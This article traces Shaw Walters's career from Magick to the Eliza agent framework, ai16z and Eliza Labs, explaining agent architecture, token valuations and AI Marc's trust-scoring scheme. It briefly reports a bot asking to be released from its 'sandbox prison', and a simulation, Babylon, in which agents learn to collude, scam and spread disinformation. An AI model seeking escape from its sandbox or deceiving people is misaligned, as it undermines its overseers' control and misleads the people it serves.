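# Shaw Walters: from open-source AI agent tools to ai16z and elizaOS

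## Who Shaw Walters is, and what they say of their early career

Shaw Walters is a programmer known for Eliza, an open-source framework for building AI agents, renamed elizaOS in January 2025. Before Eliza, they worked on virtual worlds, digital collectibles and Magick, a visual tool for building agents without code. In October 2024 they founded ai16z, an investment group whose name is a joke on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They also founded a company, Eliza Labs, to develop the software. In 2026 they announced that Eliza Labs was closing and declared the project's token dead, but said the software would continue.

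An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a message or making a trade, as well as producing text. An agent framework is the reusable code around the model that gives the agent a memory, connections to other services and a set of possible actions, so that developers don't each have to write these from scratch. Eliza is open source, meaning its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it.

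A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Most tokens are interchangeable, like coins, but an NFT (non-fungible token) stands for one particular thing, such as a picture or a plot of virtual land. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that pools funds and decides how to use them through rules and votes tied to a token. A token's market capitalisation is its price multiplied by the number in circulation. If a billion tokens are in circulation and the latest one sold for $2, the market capitalisation is $2 billion, although the project behind the token may have received very little of that. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency, values the Eliza framework at $2.5 billion. That figure makes sense only as the market capitalisation of the associated token, because nobody can buy shares in free software.

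### The names Walters works under

Walters posts on X as shawmakesmagic, the account linked in elizaOS's *Shaw + Polygon Labs Interview*. Their earlier work is harder to trace because they did it under other names. In Bankless' *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw* (2024), they said they had worked anonymously until shortly before the interview, and had switched to their real name to build a more genuine connection with the community.

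The other names are "Moon" and lalalune. In Oneirocom's *Magick*, the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub, "MOON" is second in the list of contributors. GitPedia's *Magick*, a copy of that page, links the name to the GitHub account lalalune, which has been active on Eliza since July 2024. elizaOS's *lalalune* (2026), a machine-written profile, counts 95 accepted code changes by January 2026, several of them with titles that begin "Shaw/". This prefix probably refers to Walters, since programmers often put their own name in front of their work, though the profile takes it as a sign that lalalune was helping another contributor called Shaw. These sources don't include a signed statement that lalalune is Walters. But the identification is fairly safe, because Walters says that they co-founded Magick, worked on Webaverse and created Eliza, and Moon or lalalune appears in the records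 of all three.

### From game items to agents

Walters summarized their early career for Jon Jordan, a podcast host and editor, in BlockchainGamer.biz's *Eliza Labs’ Shaw on AI agents, building AI RuneScape and P(doom)*, an interview from early 2026. They began with the wish to take a character out of the online game World of Warcraft and use it somewhere else, an idea they credit to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Cryptocurrency made little sense to them until someone showed them a three-dimensional NFT. They joined an NFT project called Webaverse, which failed, and they have been "trying to chase that dragon" ever since, by which they mean a game that runs in a web browser, does everything the big online games do, and feels alive. That led them to AI agents in 3D worlds, then to a game with TreasureDAO, a DAO devoted to blockchain games, and then to Eliza.

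An interview like this is good evidence of what Walters wanted to build and the order in which they remember events, but much weaker evidence of dates, who deserves credit for shared work, and who owned what. Walters also says some things in public so that people will repeat them. They told Jordan that they see themself as a comedian and performance artist, and that a product needs "hype spice" as well as "the real thing underneath".

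Accounts differ on whether Walters began working with AI before or after Webaverse. Walters told Jordan that Webaverse led them to AI. According to IQ.wiki, they were already testing GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as part of a small community. By late 2021 they were making a living from AI-driven characters and NFT work, and they joined Webaverse as a lead developer only after that. The Polygon Labs interview also traces their interest in agents to GPT-3's release. The two versions may be compatible, since Walters could have tested the model for a year before AI became their main work, but the version told to Jordan leaves out a period of freelancing.

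*2024 Hacking Noisbridge Notes* (2024), a collection of working notes on the lalalune account, includes some of this work. One note is a plan for a series of 10,000 NFTs called Freescape. According to the note, "moon" created much of the material and dealt with the client. Each NFT was to come with a picture, two versions of a 3D model and a file in VRM, an open avatar format that many programs can load, so that a character could be carried between virtual worlds.

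Webaverse was a more ambitious attempt. According to the description published with its code, it was an open-source game engine that anyone could host, with an endless generated world, voice chat and AI-powered characters. The working notes list dialogue, quests, descriptions, lore and an ongoing story as the text its AI systems had to produce.

Walters told Jordan that the project "got hacked and lost the treasury". In November 2022, after several weeks of contact, the Webaverse team met people posing as investors in a hotel lobby in Rome. According to crypto.news' *Crypto scammer stole $4m from Webaverse without sensitive information* (2023), the visitors had persuaded the team to move about $4 million into a newly created wallet as proof of funds. One of them photographed the balance, and the money disappeared. OODA Loop reported that Webaverse's co-founder Ahad Shams believed the thieves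 got in while taking the photograph, although they could not have seen the private key, the secret number that controls a wallet. Trust Wallet, which makes the wallet software, blamed an organised crime group and seemed to suspect malware, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Webaverse discloses $4 million theft via a mysterious social engineering attack*. The team went to the Rome police the same day and to the FBI a few days later, and told the public in February 2023. Walters is right that the treasury was stolen, but "hacked" is a loose description of what was a confidence trick. Its technical method remains uncertain, and nobody in these accounts blames Webaverse's own code.

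What came next was more complicated than the interviews suggest. According to IQ.wiki, Webaverse became MoeMate, a product built around AI characters, and Voices of VR's *Survey of Open Metaverse Technologies & AI Workflows by Adrian Biedrzycki* names Biedrzycki, known as Avaer, as co-founder of both. But the working notes place Avaer and Moon on the development team of another venture, Upstreet, which was dealing with the holders of Webaverse's NFT passes. One note is a proposal to those holders to give Avaer, Moon and their colleagues 400 deeds to virtual land, which they would keep for voting power in the DAO and not sell. Another 100 deeds would go towards partnerships, partly to win back people whom the project had disappointed. The proposal is a better guide to ownership than anything Walters says in an interview. According to it, the developers had received none of the passes in the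 first allocation and owned only a few, so they had hardly any stake in the software they were writing.

The notes also show what "agents in 3D worlds" meant in practice. One describes a plan for agents in FrameVR, a service for meeting in virtual rooms. Each agent would enter a room as a human user does, with access to the voice and video streams. It would have its own home room and a searchable memory of earlier conversations. The agent would run outside FrameVR and connect to it, so that it could keep running when no people were around and also talk to them on chat services such as Discord and Slack. The notes do not show how much of this the team built. The plan makes Walters's route from game characters to social media bots easier to follow, because an agent that runs outside a virtual world can connect to other services too.

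The only evidence for the last step, the TreasureDAO game, is Walters's remark to Jordan, which gives no title, date or role. Walters has also given another origin for Eliza. In the Bankless interview, they called it their fifth framework, after a simple JavaScript program, a Python version and other experiments, and mentioned co-founding Magick with Parzival, the founder of a venture called Project 89. According to IQ.wiki, Eliza began as an example inside Magick. These accounts could all be partly true, since programmers often reuse their own code, but only dated code can show which piece came first.

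According to IQ.wiki, Walters said in an interview for the Delphi podcast that they had lost control of an open-source project that was later sold for $75 million, and that they got nothing for it. The article does not identify the project, the buyer or the date. Shaughnessy's *Shaw* (2025), the page for the episode, lists a passage of about two and a half minutes on Walters's "journey and origins" but does not mention a sale. IQ.wiki also makes mistakes with spoken names. It calls the founder of the fundraising site daos.fun "Bowski", where Bankless has "baoskee", and calls an agent named after the trader Degen Spartan "VEGENT Spartan". The $75 million figure, also taken from speech, therefore needs some caution.

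The story is not implausible, though. An open-source licence gives contributors no share in a company that builds on their code, so if somebody buys that company, a programmer who wrote much of the software but held no shares has no automatic claim to the money.

### Getting a model to choose an action

Walters told Jordan that for years they were "battling stupid problems with the models". One was the form of GPT-3's answers, a problem familiar to most people who tried to build agents on it.

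GPT-3 continues a piece of text in a plausible way, and an agent needs something stricter than that. Suppose that a character in a virtual world can walk somewhere, speak or pick something up. The program sends the model a description of the room and a list of the three actions, and asks for an answer in a fixed form:

`{"action": "PICK_UP", "target": "lantern"}`

The program then reads the value next to "action" and runs the routine with that name. The model might well reply instead that it is dark in here, so it would probably take the lantern. Any person would understand this, but the program finds no "action" field, so the character stands still. The model might also return the right format with an action called GRAB, which does not exist. A developer can write extra code to catch the most common variants, or send the request again, but each fix takes time and money and leaves other variants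 uncaught.

Errors also compound over a series of steps. If a model gets the form right 80% of the time (an illustrative figure), an agent that needs ten correct answers in a row will get them about 11% of the time. At 99%, it will get them about 90% of the time. A moderate improvement in the model can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually works, with no change to the framework. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, kept to a requested form much more reliably, and later models improved further.

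Walters concludes from this progress that "It was never a framework problem." They told Jordan that they can plug new models into things they were building three years earlier, and the result is suddenly impressive. This is a convincing explanation of why the old agents performed badly, but a less convincing one of why nobody paid attention to them, because GPT-4 had been out for a year and a half when Eliza became popular in late 2024. According to IQ.wiki, Walters gave the podcast Unchained another explanation for the lack of attention, which was that an early Twitter agent of theirs had no connection to cryptocurrency and its speculative markets.

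### General intelligence, security and doom

Walters's view of how far AI has come changed quickly. In December 2024 they told Bankless that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might arrive in 5 to 50 years. In early 2026 they described new models running in their old software as "near AGI", and later in the same conversation said "we also have AGI". They no longer needed better models, only cheaper ones. Anthropic's Claude already wrote some server configuration better than they did, and they expected their own programming skill to stop mattering within about a year.

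This has cast doubt on Walters's original idea that players would make their own weapons and sell them across games. They told Jordan that they can now press a button to generate a weapon, take it into another game and press again to restyle it, so the trade in player-made items will not happen the way they thought. They had not given up on open games, and at the time were building Hyperscape, an open-source game like the online game RuneScape. They estimated that AI would let them make for $80,000 what they said had cost RuneScape's makers $6 million.

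Walters is wary of concentrated control over AI. They told Bankless that one possible dystopia is a future in which companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI gain control through regulation and committees decide what AI may say. By 2026 Walters was talking about games and computing services that run without an owner. They are saying what they want more than predicting that no single system will dominate.

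Walters is more cautious about what agents can safely do than their line of business might suggest. They told Jordan that agents are "really bad" at trading and governance because the models have seen almost no examples of either. According to IQ.wiki, they warned people in comments to the news site Decrypt not to hand an agent a large sum and expect profits, and pointed to an agent-run trading desk that works within limits set by smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that enforce fixed rules. Such limits cap the damage from a foolish trade but don't prevent the agent from making one.

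Walters wants to correct agents' bad judgment through practice. Their project Babylon puts agents in a simulated social network with prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and lets the agents collaborate, collude, scam one another and spread disinformation. Walters hopes agents trained there will become good traders, but also wants to know whether they can get good at all of these things. An agent that has learned to deceive other agents in a simulation may be able to deceive people outside it, a risk Walters did not discuss with Jordan.

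Jordan also asked for Walters's P(doom), the probability that a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Walters objected to the question. They said clever people feel a need to "take a hyper complex vector and turn it into a scalar number", which means reducing many quantities to one. In their view, the future will hold the best and the worst outcomes at once. They said their own P(doom) would need at least ten dimensions and would be low on some, but "mostly it's pretty high". Earlier in the same answer, they said they just don't believe in doom.

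The objection is fair when "doom" is vague, since two people who both say 20% may have different disasters in mind. It doesn't work against a well-defined event. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 isn't meant to describe the whole century, just as a 30% chance of rain isn't meant to describe all of tomorrow's weather. Walters seems to accept this later in the interview, where they imagined asking Babylon's agents for P(doom), getting 0.42, and calling it "the real P(doom) according to the market". The price in that market would be too low, because nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will die out, so traders would have little reason to make one.

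## From Magick to the Eliza framework: code and planning documents

Walters has given several accounts of Eliza's origin, and the surviving code and planning documents help establish the order of events. The oldest belong to Magick, where users drew their agents as diagrams. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Magick's repository (the online folder that holds a project's code and history) to 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

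Magick grew out of Thoth, a program from Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon. AtlasFoundation's *Thoth*, a public copy of the program, describes it as a "multishot system builder" for game designers. A multishot program calls a language model several times and uses the result of one call in the next. For example, one call might classify a player's sentence as a threat or a greeting, and the next might write an innkeeper's reply.

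Magick's GitHub page credits eight people with Thoth's original code, including Latitude co-founder Nick Walton and someone listed only as Michael, who also comes first among Magick's 27 contributors. Walters, who is second on that list under the name Moon, isn't one of the eight. Walters probably did a large share of the work on Magick, but nothing in the credits suggests that they invented the visual editor at its core.

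The fullest account of who ran Magick comes from a directory of AI tools. It lists Michael Sharpe ("Heru") as chief executive, Walters ("Moon") as chief technology officer, Andrew Da Silva ("Dragon") as CDO, which could mean design or data, and Jesse Alton ("Mr. Metaverse") as CPO, presumably for product. It also gives a launch date of 14 February 2023. Directories like this are weak evidence, but parts of the entry match more reliable sources. On the GitHub page, icons beside the names show code, platform and business work for Michael, and code and platform work for Moon. In *Army of One*, Alton (2025) confirms that he co-founded the company. The Interop's *Press & Media*, a page on Alton's own site, calls Magick "founded by Jesse Alton", which seems to conflict with the other records unless it simply omits the co-founders. The directory is the only source for Da Silva's title.

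Alton also writes that the company partnered with Google, built "the first agent development environment" and "failed spectacularly". Calling it the first is generous, because the tool began as an editor made by someone else.

### How a Magick spell works

Magick's developers called each diagram a spell. A spell is made of nodes, each of which takes in data, processes it and sends out the result. Lines called connections carry data from a socket on one node to a socket on another. A socket's colour shows what type of data it accepts, and grey sockets accept any type. Magick can save a spell as JSON, a plain-text format, so that people can share it or put it inside a larger spell.

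Most nodes don't start just because data has arrived. They need a trigger, a separate signal that tells them to begin.

Suppose developers have made a small spell to answer questions in their project's Discord channel, and someone asks "How do I add a node?" Magick's Discord connector passes the message to an input node, which sends out the text and a trigger. The trigger goes to two nodes at once. One searches the documentation for relevant passages, and the other fetches the last few messages from the channel. Magick doesn't guarantee which will run first, so both lead into a "Wait For All" node, which holds up the rest of the spell until both have finished. A prompt template then combines the question, the passages and the earlier messages into one text. The next node sends this to the language model, and the last posts the model's answer in the channel.

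If the answer is wrong, the developer can look for the node where it went wrong. E2B's *AIDE for creating, deploying, monetizing agents*, a directory entry containing Magick's own pitch, advertises a view of the graph as it runs. According to the pitch, users could build something like BabyAGI within an hour. BabyAGI, a much-discussed program from spring 2023, had a language model write its own list of tasks and work through them.

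### The Magick Plan and the first Eliza

The *Magick Plan*, a planning document posted under the lalalune account, is undated, but it links to an article on BabyAGI with April 2023 in its web address, so its author was still working on it that month or later. The author writes excitedly that "the birth of fully autonomous AI is upon us." The author also promises three goals but lists only two, which suggests a working draft more than a settled company strategy.

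The first goal, under the heading "Eliza - The First AGI Employee", was to build an agent for the team's own use. This is the earliest use of the name in the project's documents that can be roughly dated. It referred to a character here, and became the name of a framework more than a year later. The plan has no explanation of the name, but it probably alludes to ELIZA, the program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist.

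The plan describes a far more capable Eliza than the version the team meant to build first. The Eliza it describes transcribes meetings, reviews code, manages the calendar, checks in with every employee daily and can create new skills for itself. Version 1 was to have one connector, for text on Discord, and four skills: greeting newcomers, answering questions about the product, helping developers with Magick's code, and being a friend to employees in private messages, though private messages did not work yet. In this document, "AGI" therefore means little more than an agent with many separate skills.

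The most practical item in the plan is a complaint that the existing agent "speaks too often and doesn't disengage when asked to". An ordinary chatbot doesn't have this problem because every message it receives is meant for it, but in a group channel most messages are meant for someone else. An agent that replies to every line while two programmers discuss a bug makes the channel unusable, but one that replies only when someone types its name will miss a newcomer's question that it could have answered. Under the plan, Eliza would speak when it could be helpful or was already in conversation with the user, and stop when asked or when the conversation ended. The rule is sensible, but the language model has to judge when it "could be helpful", and the plan doesn't include a way to test that judgment.

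Privacy gets even less attention. Eliza was to talk "confidentially" with employees so that they would feel supported, and also to understand what everyone on the team was thinking. Employees could send it daily progress reports in private messages, and it would share the reports with the team. The author doesn't say how Eliza would separate a progress report from confidential remarks in the same message.

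The second goal was a configurator that would let customers name an agent, choose its personality and skills, connect it to Discord or Twitter and have it running within five minutes. Each skill would still be a Magick graph, but customers would see the graph editor only if they wanted to create their own skill, even though Magick's selling point had been that people who couldn't program could draw their own AI systems. In *The Augmented Founder*, a July 2023 post, Alton promised founders an "AI co-founder" but added that the product was for experienced engineers for the time being.

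### From graphs to a code library

According to IQ.wiki, users said they wanted direct help making agents, and Walters gave up on no-code tools because of their limits. The Discord example shows why a programmer might agree. Making the agent ignore other bots and answer the same person at most once every five minutes would require adding several nodes and triggers to the spell. A programmer can write the same rule in a few lines of code and see exactly what changed when somebody edits it.

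Walters rebuilt the whole system in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with extra checks for mistakes, because "intelligent agents are actually a web-based technology", as IQ.wiki quotes them. Ecosyste.ms lists Magick as a TypeScript project too, so Walters can't have meant that Magick was in the wrong language. They may have been thinking of the Python framework they mentioned to Bankless. The important change from Magick was that developers now wrote an agent as code instead of drawing it.

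An intermediate step was Cojourney, an app meant to act as a life coach and introduce users to people they might get on with. In *About the Project*, lalalune planned a three-week sprint and subscriptions of $2 and $5 a week. One task was to publish the app's agent as a separate package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, and to "make sure shawticus is owner". This strengthens the case that lalalune is Walters, since lalalune wanted the package under a name containing "Shaw".

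The next package was bgent. IQ.wiki calls it "VEGENT" and reports Walters' explanation that "Agent" was already taken on npm. PkgStats' *bgent* records the tagline "bgent. because agent was taken." Since the explanation is the same, "VEGENT" is almost certainly another mishearing in the wiki. npm's *bgent* lists shawticus as the only collaborator. The package came with an example agent named cj, which could introduce users to one another and was the default agent in Cojourney.

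The *bgent* repository has no clear date, but this version of its instructions must be later than January 2024, when OpenAI released text-embedding-3-small, a model they mention. Eliza's repository followed on 9 July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, which also lists its former addresses. It began as rubyresearch/rubyagent, then became rubyresearch/agent, rubyresearch/eliza and lalalune/eliza before moving to elizaOS. So the framework was not called Eliza at first, and Walters or a colleague brought the name back from the Magick period.

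The repository dates from July 2024, but some of the code may well be older. Three lines in the feature list of an early copy of Eliza match bgent's word for word, including "Retrievable memory and document store". The design matches too. Eliza's main parts (a runtime, actions, providers and evaluators) already had those names in bgent. IQ.wiki's claim that Eliza began as an example inside Magick is true of the character and probably of the idea, but the framework's code descends more directly from bgent.

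### One message through Eliza

Eliza's runtime is the program that keeps running, receives messages and calls everything else. To create an agent, a developer gives the runtime a character and a list of plugins. In the simplest example from elizaOS, the character is just a name and a one-line biography, "A helpful AI assistant." Developers usually also add a style of speech, sample conversations and other details.

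A plugin is a package of extra abilities, most of which take one of three forms. A provider is a function that supplies information to the model, such as the current time. An action is something the agent can do. An evaluator is a function that runs at the end of a turn, if its condition is met, to process what just happened.

Take an agent that helps to run a community workshop. A member writes on Discord, "Can you remind me an hour before we start?"

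1. The Discord plugin passes the message to the runtime, with a label for the sender and one for the room.
2. The runtime looks up earlier messages. To find relevant ones, it uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This can turn up last week's announcement that the workshop starts at six, even if it doesn't contain the word "remind".
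3. Providers add what the model can't know by itself, in this case that it is now 2:15 in the afternoon.
4. The runtime combines all this with the character and a description of the available actions, and sends it to the language model.
5. The model writes a reply and chooses an action, here one that sets a reminder for five o'clock. The runtime runs the code for that action, and the Discord plugin posts the reply.
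6. An evaluator stores the fact that this member is coming to the workshop, which may be useful in a later conversation.

The language model chooses what to do, and ordinary code carries it out. If the model misreads the start time, the reminder code will set the reminder for the wrong time. This separation also lets a developer replace the model without rewriting the reminder code, or add a blockchain wallet without changing the Discord plugin. Mistakes with a wallet are more serious, because a wrong payment is harder to undo than a wrong reminder.

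The design also addresses the complaint in the Magick Plan about the agent that talked too much. The sample actions in bgent include "wait", where the agent stops and lets the user respond, and "elaborate", where it writes another message. The model can therefore choose to stay quiet, although it can still choose the wrong action.

In Magick, the author of a spell decides the order of the steps in advance. In Eliza, every agent runs the same main loop in a fixed order, and the model picks from the available actions on each turn. This makes a new agent much quicker to set up, but its behaviour is harder to predict from the code, since a sentence in a character's biography can make two agents with identical plugins act differently.

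### Who wrote Eliza

A repository shows which account submitted a piece of code and when, but not who wrote it or what design work was done in conversation. When programmers copy code into a new repository, as seems to have happened between bgent and Eliza, they often leave the earlier history behind.

Within those limits, the evidence that Walters originated Eliza is strong. Their npm account published bgent, and the framework's repository passed through the lalalune account before reaching elizaOS. The Alliance, a GitHub group whose page links to bgent's website, hosts agentmemory, a library for storing agents' memories. The group hides its membership, so its page doesn't show who wrote that library.

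Eliza soon became the work of many people. ElizaOS's *Strategic Intelligence Report* (2025), a machine-written summary from mid-July, counts 32 active contributors and 171 accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in the month. Walters's lalalune account had fewer than 171 accepted in total by January 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Walters, because the owner of a young repository can add code directly without a pull request, and a large change counts the same as a corrected spelling. Still, it shows that he did not write most of the later software alone.

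elizaOS also shares credit in its academic citation, asking researchers to cite a January 2025 paper on the framework by Walters, Sam Gao, Shakker Nerd, Feng Da, Warren Williams, Ting-Chien Meng, Hunter Han, Frank He, Allen Zhang, Ming Wu and others. The paper's title calls Eliza "Web3 friendly", web3 being a loose name for services built on blockchains. Writing the paper is different from writing the code, and neither determines who owns the name or the copyright.

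### The software in 2026

Gitpedia's *Eliza* records version 2.0.3 on 20 May 2026. It also lists 18,484 stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and 5,551 forks, or copies under other accounts. Magick had 622 stars in May 2024. These numbers measure attention and are weak evidence of how many people run the software, since a star takes one click and many forks never change.

The developers have since moved the old branches and releases of versions 0 and 1, including the code from the ai16z period, into a separate elizaOS archive. They have also added many tests. A 2026 copy of the repository includes more than 30 benchmark suites, among them GAIA, whose questions require web searches and other tools, and SWE-bench, which consists of real programming problems. Its introduction lists the tests without scores, so it is evidence that the developers can measure their agents' performance,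 but not that the agents perform well.

By August 2026, elizaOS had grown from a framework into a set of products. It includes an Eliza app for the web, computers and phones, an optional cloud service, and versions of Linux and Android built around the agent. A family of models called Eliza-1, based on Google's Gemma 4, can run on the user's own device. The app can also operate blockchain wallets, within limits that require the user's approval. Some features don't work on every device, and many depend on plugins and permissions.

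The Magick Plan had described several of the app's functions by 2023. The app manages calendars, sets reminders and connects to messaging services, and people can use it without writing code or drawing a graph.

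## Founding ai16z and Eliza Labs: launch records and press, 2024 to 2025

Most people first came across Eliza through two bots that Walters built with it in 2024. One imitated Degen Spartan, a crypto trader who had left Twitter, and the other Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz.

By their own account, Walters had had a hard few years. They were a sound engineer in New York clubs before becoming a programmer, according to Decentralised.co's *Ep 28- From Mixing Music to Teaching Computers to Trade*. In ChainCatcher's *Top Dialogue* (2025), a translated transcript of the Delphi podcast, Walters said that a partner who had never written a line of code removed them from the GitHub page of their open-source project and sold the project for $75 million, and that Walters was suing. The transcript makes it less likely that IQ.wiki misheard the figure, but this is still one side of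 a legal dispute.

The first bot came out of a conversation with Skely, who later helped with ai16z. As Walters told Bankless, Skely missed Degen Spartan, and Walters offered to bring him back. The bot's posts were so aggressive that Twitter nearly banned it several times. It called Walters a fraud and asked to be let out of its "sandbox prison". The developers had told the model that it was in a sandbox.

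Some readers thought a team of people in Malaysia was writing the bot's posts. Elijah, an early buyer of its token, DEGENAI, suspected a scam after losing nearly all his money. He wrote to Walters to ask why they had done it, spoke with them for an hour on a video call, and bought back in.

Skely then introduced Walters to baoskee, the founder of daos.fun. After a long talk with Meow, founder of the trading service Jupiter, Walters had the idea for an AI investor.

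### The joke and the question behind it

Walters told BlockchainGamer.biz that ai16z began with jokes about a16z and a "dumb thesis": "why can't we all just invest in startups?" In the United States, young companies raise most of their money from venture funds and from people who meet a legal test of wealth or income. Most other people can't buy shares until the company goes public, when much of its growth may be over.

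Walters wanted everyone to have the hundredfold gains that a16z gets, though a venture firm makes that kind of return on a rare company and loses money on many others. Anyone could take part in ai16z, but it mainly held volatile tokens rather than stakes in start-ups. In its first week it held about $1 million in assets, mostly DEGENAI, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024).

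By May 2025 Walters had expanded the idea, telling Wilser (2025), in *Shaw Walters*, that AI would take over every job and that everyone would have to live by investing, as rich people already do. But rich people can live on their returns because they already own a great deal. Someone who loses a job and has no savings has nothing to invest, and Walters doesn't explain in the interview where that person would get the money to start.

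### Twenty minutes on daos.fun

Walters launched ai16z on 24 October 2024 on daos.fun, which was four weeks old and ran on the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *From Memecoins to Meme Hedge Funds*, a trader on daos.fun set a funding goal and had a week to reach it. If the trader succeeded, contributors received tokens in the new fund and the trader took control of the money. Each fund had an end date, which for ai16z was a year after launch. Holders could then exchange their tokens for a share of the fund's assets.

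The fund sold out in 20 minutes, before Walters could buy any of it. The translated Bankless interview gives the goal as 4,420 SOL (Solana's currency), but ChainCatcher and *DCo Podcast*, a set of notes on the Decentralised.co interview, both give 420.69 SOL, a number that combines two internet jokes. The smaller figure is almost certainly right. Elijah wrote that 80 SOL bought him 17% of the tokens, and 80 SOL is 19% of 420.69 SOL but less than 2% of 4,420. The smaller figure also fits the $75,000 that Walters later said was raised, according to CryptoSlate's *AI16z rebrands into ElizaOS as adoption grows*. That works out to $178 per SOL, close to the price that week.

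The project was meant to open up investing, but one buyer, Elijah, held about a sixth of its tokens at the start. He said he hadn't wanted so many. According to the first-week recap by ElizaOS (2024), he gave 11% of the supply to a fund for developers and creators and kept about 5%. He had already sent some tokens to Walters and another team member.

The real Andreessen soon responded on X, writing "GAUNTLET THROWN" above a picture of the bot's profile and saying in another post that he owned the T-shirt in the fund's avatar. The token's market capitalisation reached $96.6 million, then fell by nearly half within the same weekend. Andreessen's posts brought the project attention, but his firm had no connection with it.

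### How AI Marc was meant to invest

The Andreessen bot, usually called AI Marc, was supposed to find good investments by working out which people gave good advice. The launch notes published by ai16z and Walters's interviews describe roughly this process:

1. A member who holds enough AI16Z tokens joins a private chat with AI Marc and recommends a token, giving its address and how confident they are.
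2. The system records the price and follows a pretend purchase, so a bad tip costs the fund nothing.
3. It raises or lowers the member's trust score according to the result, the risk and the stated confidence.
4. AI Marc weighs the member's next tip by that score and by how many AI16Z tokens they hold.
5. If AI Marc decides to buy, it places the order through Jupiter from a wallet it controls.

Suppose Ana recommends a token at $1 and it rises to $1.50, while Ben recommends one at $1 that falls to 40 cents. Simulated purchases of $100 each would have made $50 on Ana's tip and lost $60 on Ben's, so Ana's next tip should count for more. But if Ben owns ten times as many AI16Z tokens, his advice might still outweigh hers. The launch notes contain no formula for combining track record with token holdings. The reason they give for counting tokens is to protect the fund from manipulation. Counting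 tokens stops people from gaining influence by opening a thousand accounts, but it also favours rich members with poor records.

Luck also makes it hard to identify skilled traders. The project had about 6,800 token holders after a week. If each had made five tips with an even chance of success, more than 200 would have got all five right without any skill. Walters told Delphi in January 2025 that a small number of people had turned out to be outstanding traders, which one would expect from either skill or luck. To tell skill from luck, the team would have to test the best scorers on new tips.

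A dishonest member could also build up a good score, buy an obscure token cheaply and recommend it. AI Marc's purchase would push up the price, and the member could sell to the fund at a profit. Walters told Bankless that anyone who abused the system would lose credibility. That deters scams only if the credibility is worth more than the profit from one large scam.

### Planned, shown and running

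The launch notes list three trading phases: testing, virtual and live. In October 2024 the live phase was still a plan. According to the project's FAQ, AI Marc would trade by itself "in the near future", with less human intervention. The public could see only the bots' posts and a session in which Walters coded live and explained how a bot might swap tokens.

By mid-December Walters was claiming much more, telling Bankless that AI Marc was already trading, managed about $8 million in 800 tokens and also earned money by lending tokens or supplying them to exchanges, although it was still in closed testing. A few days later, Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind ‘ai16z’ AI agent project* described the DAO's assets as "set to be traded" by the bot. The trust system would start once the platform was public. Both descriptions could be true if a small group was testing the agent in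 private, but the evidence that it was trading comes from Walters.

Press reports from this period are good evidence of what the project announced and when, but they sometimes report plans as facts. Unchained's *ai16z is rebranding as ElizaOS after request from venture firm a16z*, from January 2025, describes token holders voting on investment ideas together with AI Marc, but also quotes Walters saying that votes would take place when the DAO's voting module launched.

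Solana publishes every trade a wallet makes, but these records can't show who chose the trade, because a valid signature proves only that a person or program had the wallet's key. The team planned to move the agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't tamper with, but in October the agent was running on test servers. Token buyers later alleged in court that insiders had run the agent.

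### Where the $2.5 billion came from

AI16Z's price peaked in early January 2025. Shaughnessy put a valuation of $2.5 billion in the Delphi episode's title, while Squiffs gives the peak as $2.4 billion in *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X*.

At the end of that month, Unchained reported a price of 58 cents and a market capitalisation of $645.6 million, which implies a supply of about 1.1 billion tokens. At that supply, a one-cent rise adds about $11 million to the market capitalisation, even if only a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens trade at the new price. The 5% of the supply that Elijah kept would have been worth about $125 million on paper at the peak, but selling it all at once would have driven the price down.

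The project raised only about $75,000 at launch, and later buyers usually paid existing token holders rather than the project. The $2.5 billion doesn't measure use of the software either, because people could run Eliza or own the token without doing both.

The fund's assets are a better measure, since token holders had a claim on them. Jaupi's *Eliza Labs Launches ‘No-Code’ Platform for Creating AI Agents* gives both figures for April 2025, so readers can follow the gap between them.

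| Date | Market capitalisation | Assets | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $96.6 million | about $1 million | 97 | The Block |
| December 2024 | about $800 million | $21 million | 38 | Decentralised.co |
| End of January 2025 | $645.6 million | about $22.5 million | 29 | Unchained; CryptoSlate |
| April 2025 | about $145 million | over $25 million | under 6 | Jaupi |

The January asset figure comes from Walters's claim that the fund's assets had grown 300-fold from the original $75,000. Not all of that growth was investment return, because other people had given the fund many of its tokens. The makers of an unofficial AI Marc coin, for example, sent it 4.2% of their supply. ai16z also planned to spend 8% of its profits on DEGENAI, which it already held in large amounts, so its own purchases could raise the reported value of its assets. The prices traders paid for these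 tokens don't show whether AI Marc had picked them well.

### Eliza Labs, Stanford and a new name

By December 2024 Walters had a team of eight and no venture capital. Their company, Eliza Labs, was legally separate from the DAO, though journalists often treated the two as one. On 16 December it announced a research partnership with Stanford University's Future of Digital Currency Initiative. Professors Dan Boneh and David Mazières were to lead the work, which would study how agents can establish trust, coordinate and govern one another. Jonathan Padilla, an adviser who co-founded the initiative, told Blockworks that Eliza Labs had granted more than $250,000.

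Eliza Labs gave the money to Stanford, so the partnership isn't evidence that Stanford had tested or approved the software. Blockworks took the token's market capitalisation of over $800 million as a sign that the company could afford the grant, but market capitalisation isn't money the company held.

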